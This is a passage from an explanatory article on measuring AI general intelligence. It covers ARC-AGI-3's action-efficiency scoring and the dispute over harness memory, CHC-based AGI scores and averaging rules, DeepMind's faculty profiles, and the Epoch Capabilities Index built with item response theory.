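If the baseline is 20 actions, a system that takes 20 scores 100%, one that takes 40 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 4%. Without squaring the ratio, a system that took twice as many actions as a person would still get half the credit, which ARC Prize considered too generous. Its tests stop a system once it has used five times the baseline. Restarting a level also counts as an action, as *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) explains, but thinking does not.

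Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1/15, 2/15 and so on up to 5/15. Here is how a system might score if it got stuck on the fourth level:

| Level | Human baseline | System's actions | Level score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 100% | 1/15 | 6.7% |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 25% | 2/15 | 3.3% |
| 3 | 20 | 25 | 64% | 3/15 | 12.8% |
| 4 | 30 | stopped at 150 | 0% | 4/15 | 0% |
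| 5 | 40 | never reached | 0% | 5/15 | 0% |
| Whole game | | | | | 22.8% |

The system finished three of the five levels but scores less than 25%. A system that beats the baseline can score slightly more than 100% on a level, which can offset inefficiency on other levels. The paper's text sets the maximum at 115%, but the printed formula squares the 1.15, which allows 132%. A second cap keeps fast play on early levels from making up for unfinished ones. A system that completes three of five levels can score at most 6/15, or 40%.

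People also score low under these rules. OpenAI used the official game logs to estimate that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games, so 100% is well above what a typical person gets and 40% is not far below it.

#### Results

At release, the best commercial model scored half a percent. The scores below are all for the private games that ARC Prize uses to test commercial models.

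| Date in 2026 | Model | What the model could carry from move to move | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Its visible replies | 0.50% |
| About 1 June | Claude Opus 4.8 | Its visible replies | 1.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Its visible replies | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | Its visible replies | 30.16% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | Its visible replies | 62.7% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | Its private reasoning as well, plus summaries | 99.9% |

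OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026). A day later, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that it was the first model to reach 100% on ARC-AGI-3, though users were complaining about faults. That would be a gain over GPT-6 Astra of a tenth of a point with the more generous harness and more than 37 points with the minimal one.

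Researchers outside ARC Prize can check little of this, because they generally have access only to the public games. *Schema* (2026), for example, reports an evaluation on all 25 of them. ARC Prize says scores on the public games are not a valid measure of progress towards AGI, because these games are easier than the private ones and developers can prepare for them. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the private ones.

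### The dispute over memory

The two harnesses behind GPT-6 Astra's scores differed in what they let the model keep between moves. The *Standard harness* gives every company's model the same minimal interface. The model's visible reply carries over to the next turn, so it can leave itself notes, but the private reasoning it produces before replying does not. OpenAI examined this harness in July and found that it also discarded the oldest messages once a conversation passed 175,000 characters. The *Provider Adapter harness* keeps the private reasoning between requests and replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary, a process OpenAI calls *compaction*.

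OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning from earlier turns and turning on compaction raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth as much output. Under the original settings, the model had access to its past moves and brief notes but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work the game out again at every turn.

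ARC Prize used a minimal set-up because it wanted to know how a model copes with something nobody prepared it for, like a person who walks into the test centre for the first time. Special harnesses can defeat that purpose. Researchers at Duke University built one that took Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one public game, but the model scored 0% on another game with or without it. The researchers had put their own ingenuity into the harness, and it helped only with some games. ARC Prize concluded that a future AGI would not need that kind of help.

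OpenAI's two settings are different because they contain no strategies for the games. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, and it uses the same settings in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming product. People who play the games also remember what they were just thinking. OpenAI's argument is stronger on this point, because a test that deletes most of a system's earlier reasoning after every move is poorly suited to measuring how well the system learns from experience.

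ARC Prize's own paper gives the company some support. In March, ARC Prize acknowledged that a model might already be using its own tools behind the developer's interface, where testers can't see them. It also predicted that the best general ideas from external harnesses would eventually be built into the models, as seems to have happened with memory management.

The Standard harness is still useful for comparing companies, since each company's adapter may work differently and outsiders can't inspect the reasoning it preserves. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that many outlets, including her own, compared Astra's adapter score of 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's Standard score of 7.8%. Astra's Standard score is 62.7%. Software developer Simon Willison noted on launch day that Claude Fable 5, Astra's obvious rival, had no published result.

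ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for six settings of reasoning effort, and they contain a puzzle of their own:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The amount of reasoning hardly affects the score with the adapter. With the Standard harness it affects the score a great deal, although no reasoning works better than a little. This may be because a model without private reasoning reasons in its visible reply, which the Standard harness preserves. But if "none" really switches private reasoning off, the adapter has no private reasoning to preserve at that setting, and the score is still more than 60 points higher with the adapter. Compaction, or some other difference between the harnesses, would have to explain that. The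 usual summary of the dispute, that Astra did better because it could remember its reasoning, is probably incomplete.

ARC Prize has revised its paper, its prompt and how it reports results since the benchmark's launch. The March version of the paper gave the best score at release as 0.37%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, while the April version gives 0.50%, for Opus 4.6. By June, ARC Prize had changed the prompt because GPT and Gemini models responded to the original wording differently from other models. The largest change came with Astra. ARC Prize had said in March that its official leaderboard would not use a harness, but it now reports results for both harnesses, with labels. Constantin also reports that five metrics changed after Astra's launch, but those were OpenAI's published figures.

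### Did Astra learn more efficiently than people?

In *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), written before the benchmark's release, ARC Prize hoped that counting actions would allow the first formal comparison of how efficiently humans and AI learn. It expected people to stay ahead, because even an AI that solved a game might need far more exploration. But with the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize now thinks that once a leading model has understood a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do.

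This is a real result, but the comparison favours the machine. Human participants had about 20 minutes per game and earned $5 for each game they solved, with no bonus for using fewer actions, so pressing a key to see what happened was often easier than thinking it through. A model can think before every move for as long as its budget allows. Spending on the model was also much higher. The 62.7% run cost about $26,000 for 55 games, or roughly $475 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per attempt before bonuses.

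Priors are a bigger problem, because Chollet's formula divides by both prior knowledge and experience, but the number of actions reflects only experience gained during the game. ARC Prize tries to deal with priors by making games that require only core knowledge, but players can still use whatever else they know. Astra wrote its notes in a compact code it invented, with symbols for the objects, their positions and the order of moves. When another harness let it run programs, it built parsers, planners and search algorithms for each game, including a maze solver that it later extended to handle patrolling guards. Astra probably drew on an enormous amount of programming knowledge from its training, and the members of the public who came to the test centre had far less.

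Astra can work out an unfamiliar game from very few moves. It is still unclear whether it is more intelligent than people in Chollet's sense, because nobody knows how to quantify all of its prior knowledge.

### Closed puzzles and open-ended work

Critics also object that the games are too unlike real work. The games are deterministic, so the same move in the same situation always has the same result. A player who has worked out the rules can plan the rest exactly, and a planner or search algorithm is ideal for this. Each game also has a definite goal, and the player knows immediately when they have reached it. Someone who runs a company or a research project has to deal with chance and other people's plans, and decide which goals are worth pursuing.

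ARC Prize agrees with much of this. It acknowledges that the games do not represent the complexity of the real world, and says it warned at launch that a saturated benchmark would not be "proof of achieving AGI". It calls Astra meaningful progress towards generalization but does not claim it is AGI. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports similar doubts from outside researchers, some of whom attribute the record scores to heavy prompt optimization. That explanation doesn't fit ARC Prize's description of the adapter, which changes what the model retains and adds no advice about the games.

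In 2019, Chollet had already listed among his test's weaknesses that the format was too closed and that nobody had established its validity, meaning whether scores predict how well a system does at anything else. ARC-AGI-3 is more open than the original puzzles, but only evidence from other kinds of work could show that a system that learns these games quickly also learns a new job quickly.

The earlier low scores call for the same caution. ARC Prize deliberately looks for tasks that are "easy for humans, hard for AI", so machines are bound to do poorly on a new ARC test at first. A score of 0.5% in March was good evidence that models lacked something people have, but it did not measure their general level. Some of the paper's broader conclusions soon became outdated. The paper said in March that machines capable of highly efficient adaptation leading to major innovations were still well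 out of reach, but within six months a model was learning the games in fewer moves than most people. The games don't test innovation, so this result doesn't bear on that part of the claim. ARC Prize is now considering how to evaluate open-ended innovation, which will require a way to score work that has no known right answer.

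## Comparing a system's abilities with human abilities

Psychologists have measured people's mental abilities for more than a century, and some AI researchers want to use their tests on machines. These tests would cover a much wider range of abilities than puzzles and games do, and testers could compare each result with a person's. But *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) points out that AI researchers have debated general intelligence largely without reference to psychologists' work on it.

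### The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory

The most widely used theory of human abilities is named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. It is based on *factor analysis*, a statistical method for finding which test scores rise and fall together. For example, if people who recall stories well also tend to recall lists of words well, but are no better than others at rotating shapes in their heads, the analysis will group the two recall tests under one ability and put rotation under another.

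The theory has three levels. The bottom level contains dozens of narrow abilities, such as discovering a rule from examples. These form the broad abilities of the middle level, such as reasoning, memory and processing speed. The top level is a general factor, which reflects the tendency of people who do well on one kind of test to do well on the others. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) states that nearly all major IQ tests have adopted this approach over the past three decades.

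### An AGI score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence to score AI systems. It defines AGI as an AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency". Kevin McGrew, who helped develop the theory, is a co-author.

Hendrycks and colleagues score AI systems on ten domains, each worth 10 points, and count a system with all 100 points as AGI. They chose equal weights because they didn't know which abilities matter most in a machine. Reasoning tests predict how well people do on other mental tests, but Hendrycks and colleagues saw no guarantee that this would hold for AI.

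Each domain has several parts with their own tests and pass marks. To get both points for science, a system needs the top grade in two subjects on the Advanced Placement exams that American high-school students take. Part of the reasoning score comes from Raven's Progressive Matrices, puzzles that involve working out the missing piece of a pattern. A system gets no points if it scores below the median person, one point if it is between the median and the 90th percentile, and two points above that. It takes the test once in words and once in pictures. To get the four points for not inventing facts, a system must invent them in less than 5% of its answers to a set of factual questions, without searching the internet.

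The memory tests are stricter than a typical conversation with a chatbot. In one, the system reads a 3,000-word story and answers questions about it after 48 hours' worth of other experiences. The tester must start a new session and turn off external tools, so the system can't look back at the text.

| Domain | Examples of what the tests cover | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history | 8 | 9 |
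| Reading and writing | Understanding a manual, finding typos | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, geometry, calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, pattern puzzles, planning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Keeping track of lists, sounds and films | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recalling a story or a face days later | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Listing uses for a pencil, not inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
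| Visual processing | Recognizing, drawing and rotating objects | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribing speech, following a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading, calculating and reacting quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-4 scored zero in four domains, while GPT-5 did so only in long-term memory storage. But GPT-5 also scored zero on several parts of other domains, including avoiding invented facts, remembering sounds, visual reasoning and seven of the ten speed tests. It also failed the adaptation test, which requires sorting cards by an unstated rule that changes without warning.

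A zero often means only that the system missed a pass mark. To pass visual reasoning, a system has to score above 80% on each of five benchmarks, so a model that scores 79% on one of them gets the same zero as a model that can't process images. The zero for long-term storage is closer to a true lack of the ability, because using these models doesn't change their weights, and a new session starts without the old conversation.

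These scores are also out of date. Hendrycks and colleagues relate their adaptation test to ARC-AGI-3, which GPT-6 Astra has since come close to solving with the more generous harness. A current model would therefore probably pass the adaptation test. In 2025 they thought a score of 100% was unlikely within a year, mainly because models had problems with memory and invented facts.

### How the averaging rule decides the result

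Hendrycks and colleagues add up the domain scores, which amounts to taking the ordinary average, or *arithmetic mean*, so a high score in one domain can make up for a low score in another. Low scores reduce the *geometric mean* more. It is the nth root of the product of the n scores, so a single zero makes it zero.

| Profile | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| Nine domains at 0.9 and one at 0 | 0.81 | 0 |
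| Ten domains at 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The first system is ahead under one rule but has no general intelligence under the other. Which rule is better depends on whether the other nine abilities are of much use without the tenth. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that their total can mislead in this way. A system could score 90% despite having a kind of amnesia because it has no long-term storage, so they recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total.

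Fourati proposed a compromise, based on a family of averages that includes both rules:

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

Here s is the score in each domain and p controls how far strengths can offset weaknesses. When p is 1, this is the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and at −1 it is the harmonic mean, which lets strengths offset weaknesses even less. Fourati calculates the average for every p from −1 to 1 and takes the mean of the results. This lowers GPT-5's score from 58% to 24%, and GPT-4's from 27% to 7%.

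The 58% comes from an earlier version of the Hendrycks paper. With the later domain scores, which add up to 57%, Fourati's method gives GPT-5 about 23%.

The method's treatment of zeros is a more serious problem. A true zero would make the result zero for every p at or below 0, so Fourati replaces it with a tiny positive number. If GPT-5 had scored 1% on long-term storage instead of 0%, its arithmetic mean would have risen by a tenth of a point, but its score by Fourati's method would have risen from about 23% to about 36%. A measure that changes so much between 0% and 1% is hard to rely on, especially when many of the zeros are just missed pass marks.

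The result also depends on how finely the tester divides the abilities. Adding up the parts gives GPT-5 70% for on-the-spot reasoning, but Fourati finds that a weighted geometric mean of the same parts gives 19%, largely because GPT-5 scored zero for adaptation. With a geometric mean, each separate test adds another chance for one failure to lower the overall score.

Fourati supports the lower figures by pointing out that GPT-5 scored between about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, which is closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak evidence, since percentages on different tests have no fixed relation to each other. The stronger argument is that human abilities depend on each other, as reasoning depends on working memory, and that severe imbalance in people tends to go with impairment. But a blind adult would score zero for visual processing and a deaf adult zero for auditory processing, so the geometric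 mean would give both zero for general intelligence, which is clearly wrong.

### DeepMind's framework

In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers proposed *Levels of AGI*, a scale that rates systems by how general they are and how well they perform compared with people. It names stages such as "competent" AGI but includes no set of tests to determine which stage a system has reached.

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, set out a procedure for doing this. One of the authors is Shane Legg, who had earlier tried with Hutter to define intelligence without reference to people. The new framework starts with a list of human mental faculties, eight of them basic:

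- perception
- generation, which means producing text, speech or actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, which is knowledge and control of one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting distractions

Two more abilities, problem solving and social cognition, are composite, because they use several of the others together. Social cognition is the ability to interpret social information and respond appropriately. The list describes what a system can do without specifying how.

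The first step is to test the system on many tasks for each faculty. Each task should isolate one ability as far as possible. The tasks should stay private, so that developers can't train on them, and an independent party should check both the tasks and the results. The tasks should also vary in difficulty and format, because a test's layout may affect how well a system does.

Next, a large sample of people takes the same tests with the same instructions and tools. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least the equivalent of a high-school education.

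Finally, the testers calculate the percentage of the people that the system outperforms on each of the ten faculties. These percentiles make up the system's ability profile. Each percentile needs a margin of error, because the tasks may measure the faculty poorly and the same system can give very different answers when it repeats a task.

Burnell and colleagues illustrated this only with hypothetical systems. They considered existing benchmarks inadequate, partly because many are public, and found large gaps in their coverage of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. In a company blog post, *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a Kaggle competition to design tests for these five faculties. The prizes totaled $200,000, entries closed on 16 April 2026, and the organizers planned to announce the winners on 1 June. Such tests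 would provide material for the first step, but a profile also requires the human sample.

### Profiles of real systems

In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) measured six AI systems on 18 abilities, which cover memory, control of attention and action, understanding of objects and space, and social communication. They rated how much of each ability the items in existing benchmarks demand, from 0 (none) to 5 (a level that only a small minority of people have). They then inferred each system's level on each ability from the items it got right and wrong.

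Some researchers compare measuring a system's abilities to measuring a high jumper's. Knowing that an athlete cleared 85% of attempts is little help in predicting the next jump unless we also know how high the bars were. If we know that the athlete can clear two metres, we can predict failure at three.

Prunty and colleagues also asked 410 employees in six occupational domains how important each ability was for their work. They found that AI systems' performance varied more across abilities than across model families. If this holds more widely, an employer whose system is weak in one ability may gain little by changing suppliers.

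To judge how well a system suits a job, Prunty and colleagues weight its abilities by their importance to that job. Like other averages, the resulting score can hide a serious weakness. If a job depends 90% on reasoning and 10% on long-term memory, a system with perfect reasoning and no long-term memory scores 90%, but it will fail whenever the work depends on something it learned last week. Prunty and colleagues acknowledge that their score doesn't check whether a system meets a minimum level. They recommend using it to decide where to run a trial, not to replace it.

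### Whether the tests measure the same thing in a machine

A psychological test is useful for what it indicates about a person beyond the test. Someone who can repeat a long list of words backwards probably has a good working memory, which helps with many other tasks. A language model that does the same can refer to the list in its input at every step. GPT-4 got full marks for working memory of text, but this is poor evidence that it could keep track of a complicated situation as well as a person with the same score.

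Familiarity with the questions is another problem. In one question used by Hendrycks and colleagues, Mary picks up a closed can of crisps in a supermarket, and the test-taker must say whether she is likely to know that the crisps are mouldy. A person answers by thinking about what Mary can see. Prunty and colleagues warn that a model may answer such questions because they resemble others in its training data, and could therefore fail in a situation that looks different. Psychological tests are often short and widely published, so the training data is more likely to contain similar questions.

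Hendrycks and colleagues suggest rewording the questions or using similar new ones, and they keep their own pattern puzzles private. Burnell and colleagues want all test items kept private. These precautions help against memorized answers, but they don't show that success at a task predicts the same things for a machine as for a person. Burnell and colleagues agree that researchers still need to establish how each faculty relates to practical work.

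A human category such as speed can fit a machine badly. Speed makes up a tenth of the Hendrycks score, and a test in another part of the score has a time limit in milliseconds. But a machine's response time depends partly on its hardware and network connection, so Burnell and colleagues measure speed separately and leave it out of their ten faculties.

The two groups also disagree about tools. Hendrycks and colleagues call it a "capability contortion" when a system uses a huge working memory or a search engine to make up for poor long-term memory. They think these workarounds are inefficient, fail on work that lasts weeks, and hide what the system lacks. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose how the parts work and customers use the parts together. They acknowledge that when a system looks up a historical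 date, the test measures its ability to search rather than its memory.

Whether to test a system with its tools available depends on the purpose of the test. A researcher who wants to know why a system fails should turn the tools off, while an employer should leave them on. Because the same system can have a severe memory deficit without tools and none with them, a profile of its abilities is incomplete unless it states which tools were available.

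### Which people to compare it with

The pass marks in the Hendrycks definition correspond to different groups of people, though *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) rates the definition highly for naming its reference group, the "well-educated adult." The verbal fluency tests require the level of a typical well-educated adult, full marks on the pattern puzzles require the 90th percentile, and the mathematics tests include competition problems and multivariate calculus. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that 100% represents someone who has mastered every tested area, not simply someone with a college degree. Few people would reach it, so a system could fall well short of 100% and still do better than most well-educated adults on the same tests.

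DeepMind's use of percentiles makes the comparison clearer, but requiring a system to score above the median on all ten faculties sets a standard that few people meet. By definition, half the sample is above the median on any one faculty. If the faculties were unrelated, only 1 person in 1,024 would be above the median on all ten. With bell-shaped scores and a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of faculties, about 1 in 11 would be. A system that meets the requirement therefore has more even strengths than most people.

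The result also depends on which people are sampled. A system might know more law than 99% of a representative sample and less than any practising lawyer. It would score high in a comparison with people in general, but that would be a poor reason to let it handle a court case. *Levels of AGI* compared systems with skilled adults for its "competent" stage, a comparison closer to what an employer wants to know.

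*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that the Hendrycks definition also leaves open whether a system must act without being asked or need only perform well when prompted. A well-educated adult can notice that something needs doing and start on it, whereas a system could pass nearly all of these tests by answering questions.

### Uneven profiles and human generality

Researchers call an ability profile "jagged" when it combines very high and very low scores. Human profiles are uneven too, but employers can usually assume that an adult who is good at accounting can also recognize a face and remember yesterday's conversation. Prunty and colleagues argue that such assumptions are unsafe for AI, since a system may know more facts than any person and still struggle to act reliably in a cluttered visual scene.

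A single level is hard to interpret when a system's abilities are uneven. A system in the 99th percentile on nine faculties and the 20th on the tenth could be rated "expert" by its average or well below "competent" by its weakest faculty. Users could not predict from either label which tasks the system will fail. The profile of scores across faculties at least shows where to look, and users can work around a predictable weakness more easily than a smaller one that appears at random.

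Human abilities may not be general in the first place. Evolution shaped them for a particular kind of body and environment, and Legg and Hutter suspected that the brain might be quite specialized. Factor analysis also introduces a bias, because it identifies abilities from differences between people. It therefore misses any ability that every healthy adult has to the same degree, and a machine may lack exactly those abilities.

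Hendrycks and colleagues use humans as their starting point because there is no other example of general intelligence. Burnell and colleagues, more modestly, expect that some human faculties won't matter for AI and that AI systems will have abilities with no human equivalent, such as perceiving distances with lasers. They plan to revise their list as they learn more. A human profile can show where a machine falls short of people, but it doesn't measure abilities that only the machine has.

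## Combining many test scores into one number

A tester who doesn't trust a human list of abilities can apply factor analysis to the machines' scores. Like people, language models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, even in subjects that seem unrelated. If one underlying quantity explains most of the differences between models' scores, a single number could replace dozens of scores.

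### A general factor in language models

The *correlation* between two tests is a number from −1 to 1. It is close to 1 when the models that do best on one test also do best on the other, and close to 0 when a model's score on one is no help in predicting its score on the other. A *correlation matrix* lists the correlation for every pair of tests. Suppose researchers give many models three tests and get this matrix:

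| | Mathematics | Coding | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Coding | 0.9 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Images | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 |

The *first principal component* is the weighted sum of the three scores that varies most from model to model, when the squares of the weights add up to 1 and all tests use the same scale. In this example, mathematics and coding each get a weight of about 0.61 and images 0.52, and the component accounts for 80% of the variation. The *second principal component* accounts for as much of the remaining variation as possible, here 16% of the total. It gives images a positive weight and the other two tests negative weights, so a model scores high on it if it is better with images than its overall level would suggest.

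A general factor is a hypothesis that the tests correlate because some unobserved quantity raises or lowers all the scores together. The first principal component often ranks systems similarly, but it only summarizes the scores.

Early studies of language models found strong common factors. In 2023, David Ilić analysed 1,232 models from one public leaderboard and 88 from another, and reported that a single factor accounted for 85% of the variance. The same year, Ryan Burnell and colleagues examined 29 models on 27 tasks and found that three factors described the results better than one: reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling. These results are now dated, because the models were far weaker than current ones and most of the tests have saturated.

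Later work also found more than one dimension. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* mentions an analysis titled *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress. "Claudiness" is a joking name for the second component. Anthropic's Claude models stood out on it because they did better at agentic tasks, and worse at images and mathematics, than their general level would suggest.

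### Why one factor need not be one ability

A common factor describes differences between models and may not correspond to anything inside any of them. Suppose every model consisted of two programs with no shared parts, one for coding and one for history. Companies with bigger budgets would build better versions of both, so coding and history scores would be correlated across companies. Factor analysis would find a strong general factor, even though improving a model's coding program would not improve its history scores.

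Real models aren't built like that, but their developers use similar methods and much the same text, and they usually improve many skills at once. Older models are worse at nearly everything. On Epoch's index, a small model from April 2023 scores 54 and a leading model from June 2026 scores 162. Over a range that wide, almost any two tests will correlate. The correlations are probably much weaker among the leading models of a single month, which are the ones buyers have to choose between.

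To test for a shared ability, researchers could train a single model further on one skill and see which of its other scores improve. This experiment would be better evidence than a correlation across hundreds of models.

The factor also depends on who takes the tests. When *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* added human results to the AI scores, a single scale of difficulty no longer worked well, because some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for models. The paper instead scores each test-taker on four abilities.

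### The trouble with averages

The simplest way to combine scores is to average them. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, publishes an Intelligence Index that is a weighted average of this kind. It revised the index twice within about a week in September 2026, and TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı* gives the scores of the two leading models under each version:

| Version of the index | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
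|---|---|---|
| 4.1.1 | 66 | 61 |
| 4.2, four days later | 57 | 55 |
| 4.3, three days after that | 53 | 53 |

A five-point lead disappeared when Artificial Analysis revised its index, although neither model had changed. It dropped a saturated science test and added several new tests, including ones of terminal work and workflow automation, at which Astra is stronger. It also raised the share of private tests from 20% to 45%. There were good reasons for these changes, but they were unrelated to which of the two models is more capable.

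An average also requires every model to take the same tests. This is impractical over several years because benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*. Current models all get nearly full marks on a test that separated the models of 2023, and those older models would have scored close to zero on many current tests. Comparing models released years apart requires a method that links different tests.

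### Item response theory

Educational testers faced this problem long ago with students who had taken different exams. Their solution, *item response theory*, estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the items together. A common version uses this formula:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - d)}}$$

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, d is the item's difficulty and a is its *slope*. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. With a slope of 1, the chance is 73% when ability is one unit above difficulty, 88% when it is two units above and 27% when it is one unit below. A larger slope makes the chance of success change faster around the 50% point. Ability is *latent*, meaning that testers don't observe it directly but infer it from successes and failures.

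Suppose model A has taken one test, model B has taken another, and model C has taken both. Each test has a slope of 1, and a model's score is the share of items it gets right.

| | Test X | Test Y |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 73% | not taken |
| Model B | not taken | 50% |
| Model C | 88% | 27% |

On test X, A is one unit above the difficulty and C is two units above it, so C is one unit more able than A. On test Y, C is one unit below the difficulty and B is level with it, so B is one unit more able than C. B is therefore two units more able than A. B's raw score is lower than A's because test Y is three units harder than test X. The formula also predicts the missing scores, about 12% for A on test Y and about 95% for B on test X.

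The comparison between A and B depends on C, the model that links the two tests. If C's developer had trained it on questions like those in test Y and it had scored 50% there, test Y would look easier and B's lead over A would shrink to one unit, even though A's and B's scores hadn't changed. The calculation also takes the slopes as given, because one linking model isn't enough to estimate them. With hundreds of models and dozens of tests, each linking model affects the result less, and the slopes can be estimated.

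### The Epoch Capabilities Index

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) applied this approach to AI by treating each benchmark as a single item. Epoch AI wrote the paper with researchers from Google DeepMind, which funded it. Epoch used the method to build the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combined 41 benchmarks in mid-2026, according to its *Overview*.

The scores come from Epoch AI's own tests, independent leaderboards and developers' reports. Developers may report only flattering results, so Epoch relies on the other two sources to limit this bias. It looks for benchmarks that are varied, economically valuable, widely used and not yet saturated. Every score must lie between 0 and 1, which excludes rankings based on people choosing between two answers.

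Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the current version estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty and slope. It rates a benchmark as hard if models that do well on other benchmarks do badly on it, so nobody has to decide difficulty in advance. It uses only benchmark scores, so a model gets no credit for being new or expensive to train.

Epoch estimates capabilities and difficulties with a *Bayesian* method, which starts by allowing a very wide range of values and then gives more probability to combinations that would make the observed scores likely. It allows for noise, which differs between benchmarks and shrinks as expected scores approach 0 or 100%. The method draws thousands of plausible combinations, and a model's ECI is its average capability across them. Epoch also publishes a 90% interval, which leaves out the lowest and highest 5% of the draws. Epoch includes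 only models with at least four scores between 10% and 90%, because it is hard to tell from scores near 0 or 100% how far a model's capability is from a benchmark's difficulty.

Slopes matter because benchmarks differ in how sharply they separate models. Epoch illustrates this with two benchmarks of equal difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a shallow slope, while ARC-AGI has a steep one:

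| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

A rise of 47 percentage points on ARC-AGI represents the same gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) as a rise of 20 points on WeirdML. ARC-AGI is better at distinguishing models of similar capability, but it saturates sooner.

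#### Anchors and uncertainty

The formula uses only the difference between capability and difficulty. Adding ten to every capability and difficulty would not change any prediction, nor would doubling every difference and halving every slope. Epoch therefore has to choose a zero and a unit, which it does by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, much as the Celsius scale once fixed the freezing and boiling points of water at 0 and 100. Because the zero is arbitrary (GPT-5 scored 2.7 on an earlier version of the scale), it makes no sense to call a model with an ECI of 150 "15% better" than one with 130.

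The two anchor models' scores have no uncertainty because they are fixed by definition. Every other model's interval describes its position relative to them. Epoch fits all the results together, so a model's score can also change when other models' results are added. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, scores 154.0 in one Epoch data set and 153.1 in another.

A single index hides uneven abilities. Epoch warns that a highly specialized model can get a low ECI despite being very capable in its field, and it publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155 does as well on mathematics benchmarks as a typical model with a general index of 160. Epoch also sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, train for particular benchmarks more aggressively than other developers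 do, which would inflate their models' scores.

### The frontier since GPT-4

The table below shows some models that had the highest ECI when they came out, based on Epoch AI's data from 1 September 2026, two days before GPT-6 Astra's launch. The ranges come from an older version of the fitting procedure, which repeated the calculation on 500 random resamplings of the data.

| Release | Model | ECI | 90% range |
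|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | 128.8 | 124.2–130.7 |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130 | anchor |
| September 2024 | o1-mini | 136.6 | 133.0–138.0 |
| December 2024 | o1 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| April 2025 | o3 | 147.1 | 145.3–148.5 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150 | anchor |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
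| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

Claude Fable 5 leads GPT-5.5 Pro by 0.8 points, but their ranges overlap almost completely, so it is unclear from the data which is more capable. Larger changes are clearer. The best score rose by about 4 points in the 15 months from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then by 20 in the next 14 months. The 20-point rise is set by definition, because the scores at the start and end of that period are the scale's anchors, but the data show that the earlier rise was only about a fifth as large.

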